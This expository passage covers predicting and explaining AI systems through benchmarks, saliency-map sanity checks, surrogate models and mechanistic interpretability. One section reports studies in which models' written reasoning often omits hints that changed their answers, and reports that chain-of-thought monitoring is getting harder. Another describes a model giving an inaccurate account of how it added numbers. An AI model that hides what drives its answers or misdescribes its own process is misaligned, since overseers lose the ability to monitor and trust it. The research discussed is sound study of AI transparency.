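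**Interaction with other systems** can produce behaviour that no system shows alone. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions among the parts of a weapon, or between autonomous systems in a swarm, can create feedback loops. Even simple rules can cause problems. Suppose two uncrewed boats are each programmed to stop for any vessel within 200 metres and let it pass. Each boat behaves perfectly in trials with crewed ships, which always carry on. When the boats meet each other in a narrow channel, both stop, and neither moves again. Anyone who had read both programs could have foreseen this, but only by considering them together.

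**Learning in use** changes the system, so earlier test results describe a version that no longer exists. It is rare, and Stadelmann and colleagues know of no widely used language model that does it. But for a forecaster, an update from the supplier has much the same effect, as does a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, which changes the input but not the weights. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* allows for this by letting the forecaster use the system's whole history as well as its present input.

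### Errors that only look senseless

Stadelmann and colleagues argue that many of AI's strangest mistakes are to be expected given how it works. A trained model gives the most probable answer given its training data, and that answer is sometimes false.

One example is a language model's answer to an altered riddle. A surgeon, who is a boy's father, says that he can't operate on the boy because the boy is his son. Who is the surgeon to the boy? The riddle says that the surgeon is the father, but the model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the right answer to the well-known version, which tests whether people assume that surgeons are men. The well-known version appeared many times in the model's training data, so "mother" was the likely reply to anything that resembled it. The mistake looks absurd, but someone who knew the famous riddle and how models learn might well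 have predicted it.

This is a reasonable explanation of why such errors occur, but it gives only limited help in predicting them. Predicting them requires knowing which familiar patterns the training data contains and how closely a new question must resemble one before the model goes wrong. Outsiders usually can't check which patterns a closed commercial model was trained on, and finding out how close the resemblance must be requires experiments.

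The paper also shows how quickly small error rates add up. If an inspection system is wrong about 5% of images and each item needs 30 images, the chance of at least one error per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. This assumes that the errors are independent. If they all came from a few badly lit items, most items would have no errors, and an inspector who knew about the lighting could tell which ones to check by hand.

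### Forecasting success task by task

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and its result is usually an average. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, explain why this average is a poor basis for prediction. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics competition. That score does not help to predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard, and it is little help in predicting how the model would do on a different mathematics test.

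Their method, which Nature published in 2026, rates questions and models on the same scales. The team wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a subject or understanding what other people believe. A level of 0 means the question does not need the ability, and 5 or above means it needs a great deal. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales. The researchers tested 15 models on the questions and used the results to estimate each model's level on every scale.

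With only four scales, a model might have abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2. If a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model should fail, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question needs 4. In practice, the team trained a separate program to turn the demands into a probability of success. It predicted results on individual questions better than programs that used the question's text instead of the scales. The advantage was greatest on new tasks and new benchmarks, where the other programs had no similar examples to draw on.

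Two of the scales measure properties of the question rather than abilities. One records how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised a common one. The other records the question's size, because ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one sum, even though none of them needs more skill. The same effect appears in the 30-image inspection.

The 15 models are now old, and all worked with text. Forecasting the boat's misses this way would require writing scales for sonar images, perhaps for ripples, range and the amount of marine growth, and testing whether they work.

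### Right once or right every time

Even a good forecast for each question does not tell us whether a model will give the same answer tomorrow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 18 recent models with 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. The Google team put each question to each model six times.

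The six answers were used to calculate how often a model would be right in a single try and how often it would be right in four tries out of four. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six scores 83% on the first measure but only 33% on the second. The strictest measure requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, or sixteen in a row.

| Model | Right in a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right in all four tries | Right in all sixteen tries across a family |
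|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% in a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. Some of the fall occurs because sixteen tries give more chances to fail than one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, it would get all sixteen right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better because its errors recur on the same few questions, as the nearly equal figures in its first three columns suggest. One try at a question is therefore a good guide to how this model will do on the next. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often answers a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Across all 18 models, about half of the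 shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes.

These figures overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. The models also had no tools, such as a program to enlarge part of a picture. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and in 8% the answer fitted a familiar version of the question or relied on a false premise, much as in the surgeon riddle.

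How difficult people found a question was a poor guide to the models' errors. On the candidate questions, human volunteers did worst at logic and mathematics and best at looking at pictures, while the models did the opposite. An operator may therefore be wrong to assume that a system that can do the hard part of a job can also do the easy part.

Success on one question was also a poor guide to success on the next. For the twelve best models, most families with any failures had them on just one of the four questions, and the model got the other three right every time. Different models, however, tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three versions together had only 11 wrong answers in 324. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* had suggested using the failures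 of other systems, especially stronger ones, as a warning about the system being assessed. A navy with several detectors could try this cheaply by running them all on the same sonar images, though this would not reveal a mine that they all missed.

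## Explicability: whether anyone can say why a system did what it did

Explicability concerns why a system did what it did. Someone who knows that a detector fails in fog can predict those failures without knowing their cause, but the engineer who has to repair it needs to know the cause, and the officer who has to account for a ship it missed may too. Writers in different fields use the word "explicability" for different things.

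### Meanings of the word

Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed explicability as a principle of AI ethics in 2018, as Cheon recounts in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (2025). It combines intelligibility, which answers the question "How does it work?", and accountability, which answers "Who is responsible for the way it works?" A system can have one without the other. A navy could name the officer who is responsible for the minehunting boat even if nobody knew why the network gave the missed mine a score of 0.12. Engineers could also find the cause of the low score while the navy and its supplier still disagreed about who was to blame.

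French writers use "explicabilité" for what English speakers usually call explainability. *Identifier le "bon" niveau d'explicabilité pour une situation donnée* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020), a paper on choosing the right level of explanation, treats the term as a synonym of interpretability. In the paper, explicability means turning raw data into something people can understand, whereas transparency also includes handing over data that nobody can understand.

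Researchers on robot planning define explicability differently. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines it as how close a plan is to what an observer expects, given a known goal. In its example, a robot crosses a grid of squares. If the robot goes straight to its goal, its behaviour is explicable. If it takes a longer route because its arm might hit a wall, an observer who doesn't know about the arm will find the route inexplicable, even though there was a good reason for it. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) expresses the same idea as a distance between the robot's behaviour and the nearest plan the observer would have expected.

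Even in this sense, a robot's behavior can be explicable without being predictable, or the reverse. When two routes are equally short, either would look sensible, so the observer can't tell which one the robot will take. A robot may also make an odd first move that leaves only one way to reach the goal, in which case the observer can predict every remaining step and still find the whole route strange.

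Explicability here means a true and usable account of why a system behaved as it did. This is close to the French term and to the intelligibility half of Floridi's principle. The planners' definition would give odd results for the boat. If the crew expected it to miss mines on ripples and it did, its behaviour would count as explicable even though nobody could say why.

### What a good explanation has to do

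An explanation should be faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the output. Suppose the network gave the mine a score of 0.12 because of ripples in the sand, but an engineer tells the crew that the cause was the mine's short shadow. The crew would find this plausible, since people look for shadows too, so they would watch for short shadows and keep missing mines on rippled sand.

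People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. If the crew want to know why this mine scored 0.12 when a similar one on flat sand scored 0.93, the answer may be the ripples. If they are comparing it with a mine on the same ripples but closer to the boat, the answer may be the range. Both answers can be true, so an explanation is incomplete unless the comparison is clear.

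A good explanation also supports what-if questions, such as whether the network would have flagged the mine if the boat had approached from the other side. Beaudouin and colleagues list dashboards that let users test such cases. The answers also help check the explanation. For example, if the network is thought to have missed the mine because of ripples in the sand, pasting the mine onto flat sand would show whether the network then flags it.

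Finally, the audience has to be able to use the explanation. Beaudouin and colleagues ask who will receive it, how expert they are and how much time they have. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins gives the example of a map showing which parts of a brain scan led an algorithm to diagnose a tumour. A physician might be able to judge it, but most patients could not.

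Explanations also cost money and can reduce a system's performance. Beaudouin and colleagues count seven kinds of cost, including designing explanations for each use, losing accuracy when a simpler model replaces a better one, and storing records that data-protection rules may require the owner to delete. They think an explanation is worth having only if its benefits exceed these costs. By that standard, a music recommendation hardly needs an explanation, but the image recognition in a self-driving car that has crashed does.

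### One output or the whole system

Beaudouin and colleagues distinguish a global explanation, which covers how a system works in general, from a local one, which covers a single decision. A global explanation may resemble a user manual that describes the training data, known weaknesses and uses to avoid. A local one might be a record of the decision or a list of the factors that contributed most to it.

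For the boat, "the network does worse as the ripples get higher" is a global statement. It may be true even if this miss had another cause, such as a fault in the sonar. An investigator who proves that ripples hid this mine has still learned little about how the network handles weed or rock.

Robbins adds that a description of how something happened may not explain why. If he asks his daughter how she hit her brother, she could say that she raised her right arm and moved it forward at high velocity, but he wants to hear that her brother took her favourite stuffed animal. Similarly, the published account of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, describes how it simulates many games and picks the move it has explored most often. That description fits every move AlphaGo makes, but it doesn't identify what was good about any particular one.

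The reason for a decision may also fail to justify it. Robbins imagines choosing a chess move because it makes the board look balanced. The move is justified if it happens to be the best one available, but nobody should ask him for advice on the next move. Similarly, if a network flagged a real mine because of a scratch on the sonar picture, the flag would be correct but would give the crew no more reason to rely on the next one.

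### Predicting the tides without explaining them

Tide tables show how far prediction can go without explanation. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, developed a method of forecasting the height of the water in a harbour from past measurements. It treats the tide as a sum of regular waves:

h(t) = h₀ + A₁ cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

Here h is the height at time t and h₀ is the average height. Each ω sets how often a wave repeats, and its value is known from astronomy. The largest wave due to the moon repeats every 12.42 hours, and the largest due to the sun every 12 hours. The height A and timing φ of each wave differ between harbours, so the forecaster finds them by fitting the formula to each harbour's records.

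Suppose the fit gives 2 metres for the moon's wave and 0.7 metres for the sun's. The two waves peak together about every 14.8 days, when high water is 2.7 metres above average sea level. About a week later they partly cancel, and high water is 1.3 metres above average sea level. A ship's captain can plan around these figures months ahead.

The formula doesn't explain why the moon's wave is 2 metres high in this harbour and 1 metre high in another along the coast. The height depends on the depth and shape of the seabed, which the forecaster never had to model. The known motions of the earth, moon and sun explain the periods in the formula, but everything specific to the harbour comes from recorded patterns.

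This works until the harbour changes. If engineers dredge the channel or build a barrier across it, A and φ change, and the old records don't show by how much. The harbour authority then needs either a model of how the water moves or a new set of measurements. A navy facing a new type of mine likewise needs either an explanatory model or new measurements.

### Maps of what mattered

Most explanations of image networks come from a separate calculation that an engineer runs after the network has produced its output. Heat maps, also called attribution or saliency maps, colour each pixel according to a number for its importance. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several ways to calculate these numbers. The simplest is the gradient:

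E = ∂S/∂x

The gradient is the rate at which the score S would change if the pixel x became slightly brighter. The toy unit that detects a bright patch beside a shadow has weights 2, 1 and −3, with b = −1. For the picture (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), its activation is 1.3 and the gradient equals the weights, so the dark third pixel gets the value with the largest magnitude. Another method multiplies each gradient by the brightness of the pixel, which gives 1.8, 0.8 and −0.3, so the first pixel gets the largest value instead.

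Both maps are correct. The gradient shows which pixel would change the result fastest, and the product shows how much each pixel added to the total. But an operator who sees only a coloured picture may not know which one it shows.

Gradients can also miss the cause altogether. If the third pixel is bright (0.9), the unit's total is −1.1 and its activation is 0. A small change to any pixel leaves the activation at 0, so the gradient map is blank, even though the bright third pixel is what switched the unit off. A method called integrated gradients tries to solve this by adding up the gradients on the way from a "baseline" picture x̄ to the actual one:

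E = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

With the earlier picture as the baseline, the third pixel gets −1.3 and the others get 0, which accounts exactly for the drop in activation. With an all-black baseline, a common choice, the activation stays at 0 the whole way, so the map is blank again. The baseline is the alternative in "why this and not that", so the map is hard to interpret without knowing which baseline was used.

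### The 2018 sanity checks

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps as they went. Since this destroys what the network has learned, a map that explains the network should change.

The plain gradient maps did change, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map throughout. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM.

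In a second test, the team shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess the label of a new picture. Yet for a handwritten zero, the Guided Backpropagation map still marked most of the digit as relevant.

Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects and involves no training. This helps explain why they were convincing. A person who sees the outline of a bird may assume that the network relied on the bird, even though the outline comes from the picture itself. Even with integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after the team randomised several blocks of layers, although the map now differed from the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

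Later work made it less certain which methods pass these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the pictures and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained more than one object and only one of them determined the right answer. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tried, all those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects within a picture, a task closer to what the minehunting boat does.

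Researchers still use the checks on new models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, uses them to show that its maps change when the weights do. A map that fails is no use for finding faults in a network, but passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. It could still highlight the wrong thing, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out that researchers generally don't know what the correct map would be.

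### Simple stand-ins

Another approach is to build a simple model that imitates the complicated one and explain the simple model instead. LIME, the tool that marked seabed in the sonar pictures of ships and mines, does this by fitting a weighted sum to the network's scores for the altered pictures. The weights serve as the explanation.

Suppose a network scores 0.9 when a square contains both an echo and a shadow, and 0.1 otherwise. A program hides the echo, the shadow, both or neither, and finds the weighted sum that best fits the four scores:

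score ≈ −0.1 + 0.4 × echo + 0.4 × shadow

Here "echo" and "shadow" are 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. According to this formula, an echo alone raises the score by 0.4, but in the real network an echo makes no difference without a shadow. The formula splits a rule about a combination into two separate contributions, because a weighted sum can't represent anything else.

A stand-in can also reproduce every output and be wrong about the cause. If all the rippled squares in the test pictures happened to be far from the boat, a formula based only on distance could predict the misses perfectly, even if the ripples were the real cause. A navy that trusted the formula would then send the boat closer and still miss the mines. To find out which factor matters, testers have to change one while keeping the other the same.

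### A model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Someone who reads it observes only part of the model's state, because the text leaves out the activations that determine which word comes next. It is useful as an explanation only if it includes what influenced the answer.

One way to test this is to plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion from the user or information about the question that gave an answer away, for a total of 41,832 runs. In the 10,276 runs where the hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

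The rate at which models acknowledged hints in their reasoning varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and developer predicted the rate better than its size did. Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency, at 35.5%, followed by hints that invited them to agree with the user, at 53.9%. A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. In a simpler keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did.

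These figures depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart and hardly agreed on some hints. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Such changes would make the models look less faithful than they are.

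Models trained to reason at length seem to be better in this respect. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they are significantly more likely than models without such training to mention the cues that influence them. Young also cites Baker and colleagues' argument that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even when it isn't fully faithful. A supervisor who reads a plan to break a rule can stop the model without knowing everything that led to the plan. But not finding such a plan is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

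This kind of monitoring may be getting harder. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties such monitoring relies on are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

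### Is there a duty to explain?

Because faithful explanations are so hard to get, people need to decide when to insist on them. Robbins argues that the general demand for explicable AI is misdirected, because the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it could do, regardless of who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing, and it doesn't follow that all children should be explicable.

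A rule that all AI must be explicable would also exclude useful systems that carry little risk. Robbins's example is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. He says it can't cause harm, because any case it misses would have gone unnoticed without it. But he mentions in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one. The minehunting boat carries the same risk, since its crew may treat a square without a flag as safe.

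Robbins also argues that an explanation only helps someone who already knows which reasons are acceptable. A bank employee can overrule a loan refusal based on the applicant's height and accept one based on debt and income. But if the bank knows which factors are acceptable, it can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation, a stricter position than many of the principles he criticises.

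The catch is more persuasive for loans than for sonar. An officer can see that a scratch on the sonar image is a bad reason to flag a mine without being able to list all the good reasons. Early programs that relied on hand-designed features also often worked poorly. Robbins accepts that explanations can reveal new factors, such as a link between a certain eye colour and a disease. He suggests that people could then program those factors in by hand, but this again assumes that someone can write the rule down.

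Cheon defends explicability as a "prima facie" duty, one that holds unless there is a good reason to override it. Greater accuracy in medical diagnosis might be such a reason, as might the time an explanation takes in an emergency. Anyone who overrides the duty must justify doing so, and Cheon holds that the trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept it.

On this view, explanations help people who use a system decide for themselves whether to follow it, and give the people affected by its decisions good grounds to trust it. Robbins recognises only the first purpose, so he directs explanations to the user. He argues that a loan applicant couldn't judge whether a given ratio of debt to income justified a refusal. Cheon replies that applicants need the explanation to make that judgement, even if they also need further knowledge.

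Cheon argues that trust requires more than reliability, because a trustworthy party must be competent and also respond to the interests of those who depend on it. A machine can be competent, but only the people and institutions around it can respond to those interests. They can't check whether its decisions are fair if nobody knows what the decisions were based on.

Like Preece and colleagues, Cheon accepts proven drugs whose mechanism is unknown, provided that people know when to use them and when not to. A navy might make the same argument for a thoroughly tested mine detector, especially since Cheon is mainly concerned with systems that judge people, such as those used in sentencing or hiring. But the navy would have to know when not to use the detector, and it can learn that from its tests only for the kinds of mine and seabed they included.

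## Why an algorithm can be observable without being explainable

The engineers responsible for the minehunting boat can read all 5.5 million weights in its network, yet they cannot say why a mine on rippled sand scored 0.12. This may sound contradictory, because the weights and the picture completely determine the score. The argument that there is no contradiction has three premises:

1. Anyone who has a network's weights and an input can obtain every number in the computation.
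2. Explaining the output takes a true account that a person can follow and use to answer what-if questions.
3. The numbers alone do not amount to such an account.

It follows that someone can observe a network completely and still be unable to explain what it did.

### What the numbers leave out

Few people would dispute the first premise. The definition of an explanation is easier to challenge, because an engineer with a copy of the network can answer what-if questions by running it. But each run only shows her the result for the picture she tested. If she tries the mine on flat sand and the score rises to 0.93, she still has to run other pictures to find out how weed or partial burial would affect the score.

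Suppose she knew that the network treats regular dark stripes as background and discards the mine's shadow along with them. She could then work out in her head that a mine on weed would probably be safe from this fault, but a mine among the ridges left by a trawler's net would not. She would also have some idea of what to change. The printout of activations does not contain this kind of explanation.

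Such a sentence is hard to find partly because a single unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the usual explanation, called superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts.

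Suppose two units represent anchor chains, tyres and lobster pots. A chain produces the activations (1, 0), a tyre (0, 1) and a lobster pot (0.7, 0.7). An engineer who sees 0.7 on the first unit can't tell a lobster pot from a faint chain. Reading both units usually distinguishes them, although a faint chain beside a faint tyre also gives (0.7, 0.7). This encoding works well enough if chains and tyres rarely lie together. But an engineer who starts from the activations doesn't know which pairs of numbers correspond to which objects, or even that there are three kinds of object to look for.

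The full record is also too long to take in. Reading out the boat's weights at one a second would take about two months without a break, and every square of seabed adds half a million activations. Length alone doesn't rule out an explanation, since one sentence can describe a program that takes a million steps to add up the whole numbers from one to a million. But somebody has to notice the pattern in the steps and check that it holds throughout.

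### A chip with every transistor in view

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods that neuroscientists use on brains to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers already understood how the chip worked, so Jonas and Kording could judge whether the methods found the right answer.

Another group had already removed the casing from a virtually identical chip, photographed the silicon under a microscope and mapped the connections between all 3,510 transistors. This made it possible to simulate the chip and record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes per second. Jonas and Kording recorded the chip as it loaded the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

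They deleted transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study an animal with a damaged brain region. Deleting any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and deleting any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining deletions stopped only one game, even though the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that have nothing to do with any particular game. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

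Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five examples in the paper directly helped to set it. A statistical test called Granger causality, which measures whether past values of one signal help to predict another, correctly linked the chip's registers (small stores for numbers) to its accumulator (the register that holds running results). But in Pitfall, it did not detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

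Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. One followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. They identified these by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Someone without that knowledge would have seen the six patterns but not known what they meant.

The methods found real structure but missed what an engineering student learns about a processor, namely that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit, whose adders consist of logic gates made of transistors.

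This doesn't rule out that another analysis could recover the design. Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naive, and they think deleting transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of loading a game. The chip is also explicable to anyone who has studied its design. A trained neural network may be harder to explain, because nobody designed any adders it might contain.

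### A network that adds by turning a circle

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and activations, the method it uses. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* to explain a method of addition that a network had learned in training.

The task was to add two whole numbers below 113 and subtract 113 if the total reached 113 or more, as people subtract 12 when they add hours on a clock. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was a small transformer, the type behind language models, with just over 200,000 weights. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those but got most of the others wrong. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of them right.

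Nanda's team could read every weight in the network, but they couldn't see how it did addition from a list of 200,000 numbers. Nanda looked for regular waves in the weights and activations, and worked out that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation.

It first converts each number into an angle. For the input a, it looks up cos(wa) and sin(wa), and it does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, so 113 steps always lead back to the starting point. It then combines the two angles with formulas familiar from school trigonometry:

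cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The subtraction of 113 now happens by itself, because a total of 150 lands on the same point of the circle as 37. Finally, the network gives a score to every possible answer c from 0 to 112:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer, but some wrong answers come close. With k = 14, the answer 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer, 37, would score 5 and 45 would score only about 1.4, because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

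If this account is right, removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output should worsen its performance, and removing all the others should not. The team tried both and got the expected results. Removing everything except the five frequencies even reduced the network's loss by 70%, apparently because the rest was mostly noise. The team also found that 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer each work mainly on a single frequency.

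The team could also use this account to explain why the network improved so suddenly, which they could not learn from its test scores. Once they knew which frequencies mattered, they could measure how well earlier versions of the network did with those frequencies alone. The circular method had begun to form after about 1,400 passes, but results on new sums stayed poor until about 9,400, when the network started to lose what it had memorised.

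Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual effort, and it concerned one narrow task with well-known mathematics. Success can also depend on looking at the numbers in the right way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that learn to multiply in the same clock arithmetic turn multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. The networks had seemed to use a messier method, with every frequency at once, because researchers had analysed them using a kind of wave suited to addition.

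A smaller example, with 7 in place of 113, shows how. If we take the successive powers of 3 and subtract 7 from each until it is less than 7, we get 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 4, we add their positions in this list. 2 is second and 4 is fourth, so the answer is the sixth number, 1, which is correct because 8 − 7 = 1. The weights had been visible all along, but a few frequencies stood out only when the analysis put the numbers in this kind of order.

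An explanation of one network may not fit another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes an abstract method common to networks that perform modular addition, but it also describes earlier work in which different training settings led to quite different mechanisms for the same task. A navy with an explanation of the boat's network would need to check that the explanation still held after retraining.

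### Forty-five thousand readings of one small network

A network may also have more than one explanation that passes the tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the other way round. Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so a mechanistic explanation has to identify the steps the network takes and the units that carry them out.

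The network was small enough for the team to search exhaustively. They first looked for parts that could perform the whole task with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85. Then they tried to interpret each unit in those parts as a logical step, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. Each part had about 536 complete interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

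They also started from two candidate methods and looked for units that might carry out the steps of each. To test a match, they replaced the activations of those units and checked whether the output changed as the method predicted. Both methods passed perfectly, and the team found 159 ways of matching them to the network. Most of the explanations from the two searches were incompatible with one another.

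The number of interpretations grew with the size of the network. The median rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five. It fell when the team trained a network on several logical functions at once, probably because the network had less spare capacity. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working parts in its last few layers alone.

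"Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, which makes it easy for rival explanations to fit. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but they think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should show why. The circular method for addition passed much more demanding checks, but another explanation might pass them too.

It is debatable whether disagreement between explanations matters. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. A crew that only wants to know where the boat will fail to detect mines could use any explanation that predicts those failures. But an engineer who wants to fix the fault by altering particular units needs to know which units are responsible, and the explanations may disagree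 about that.

### Tracing circuits in a language model

A commercial language model is far too large for an exhaustive search. Ameisen and colleagues' method, circuit tracing, starts by training a substitute for part of the model. The substitute consists of "features", artificial units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, the team used up to 30 million features.

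In tests on a smaller model, the best version of the substitute chose the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections that make the substitute's outputs match the original's, but nobody can interpret these corrections. The method also does not explain the model's "attention", which determines what information the model carries over from earlier words.

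The researchers then draw a graph of how the features affect one another and the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of features and other nodes to about a tenth, but the smaller graph accounts for about a fifth less of the behaviour than the full one. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so they group similar features by hand to get a diagram that a person can read.

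*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". There was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

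The model's arithmetic was less like a person's. To add 36 and 59, it used some features to estimate the sum at around 92. In parallel, other features computed that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its output described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The model's reply described the method taught in schools, so a user would have had no reason to doubt it, but this was not how the model had added the numbers. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

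The feature for adding 6 and 9 also appeared in text that didn't ask for a sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This what-if test of the model's internals gave the result they expected from their account of how it worked.

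Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### The results of 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, challenged the idea that networks are tangled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he revisits some of the evidence that had persuaded researchers, himself included, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. The best-known example was a unit in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks the unit responds to a V shape they share.

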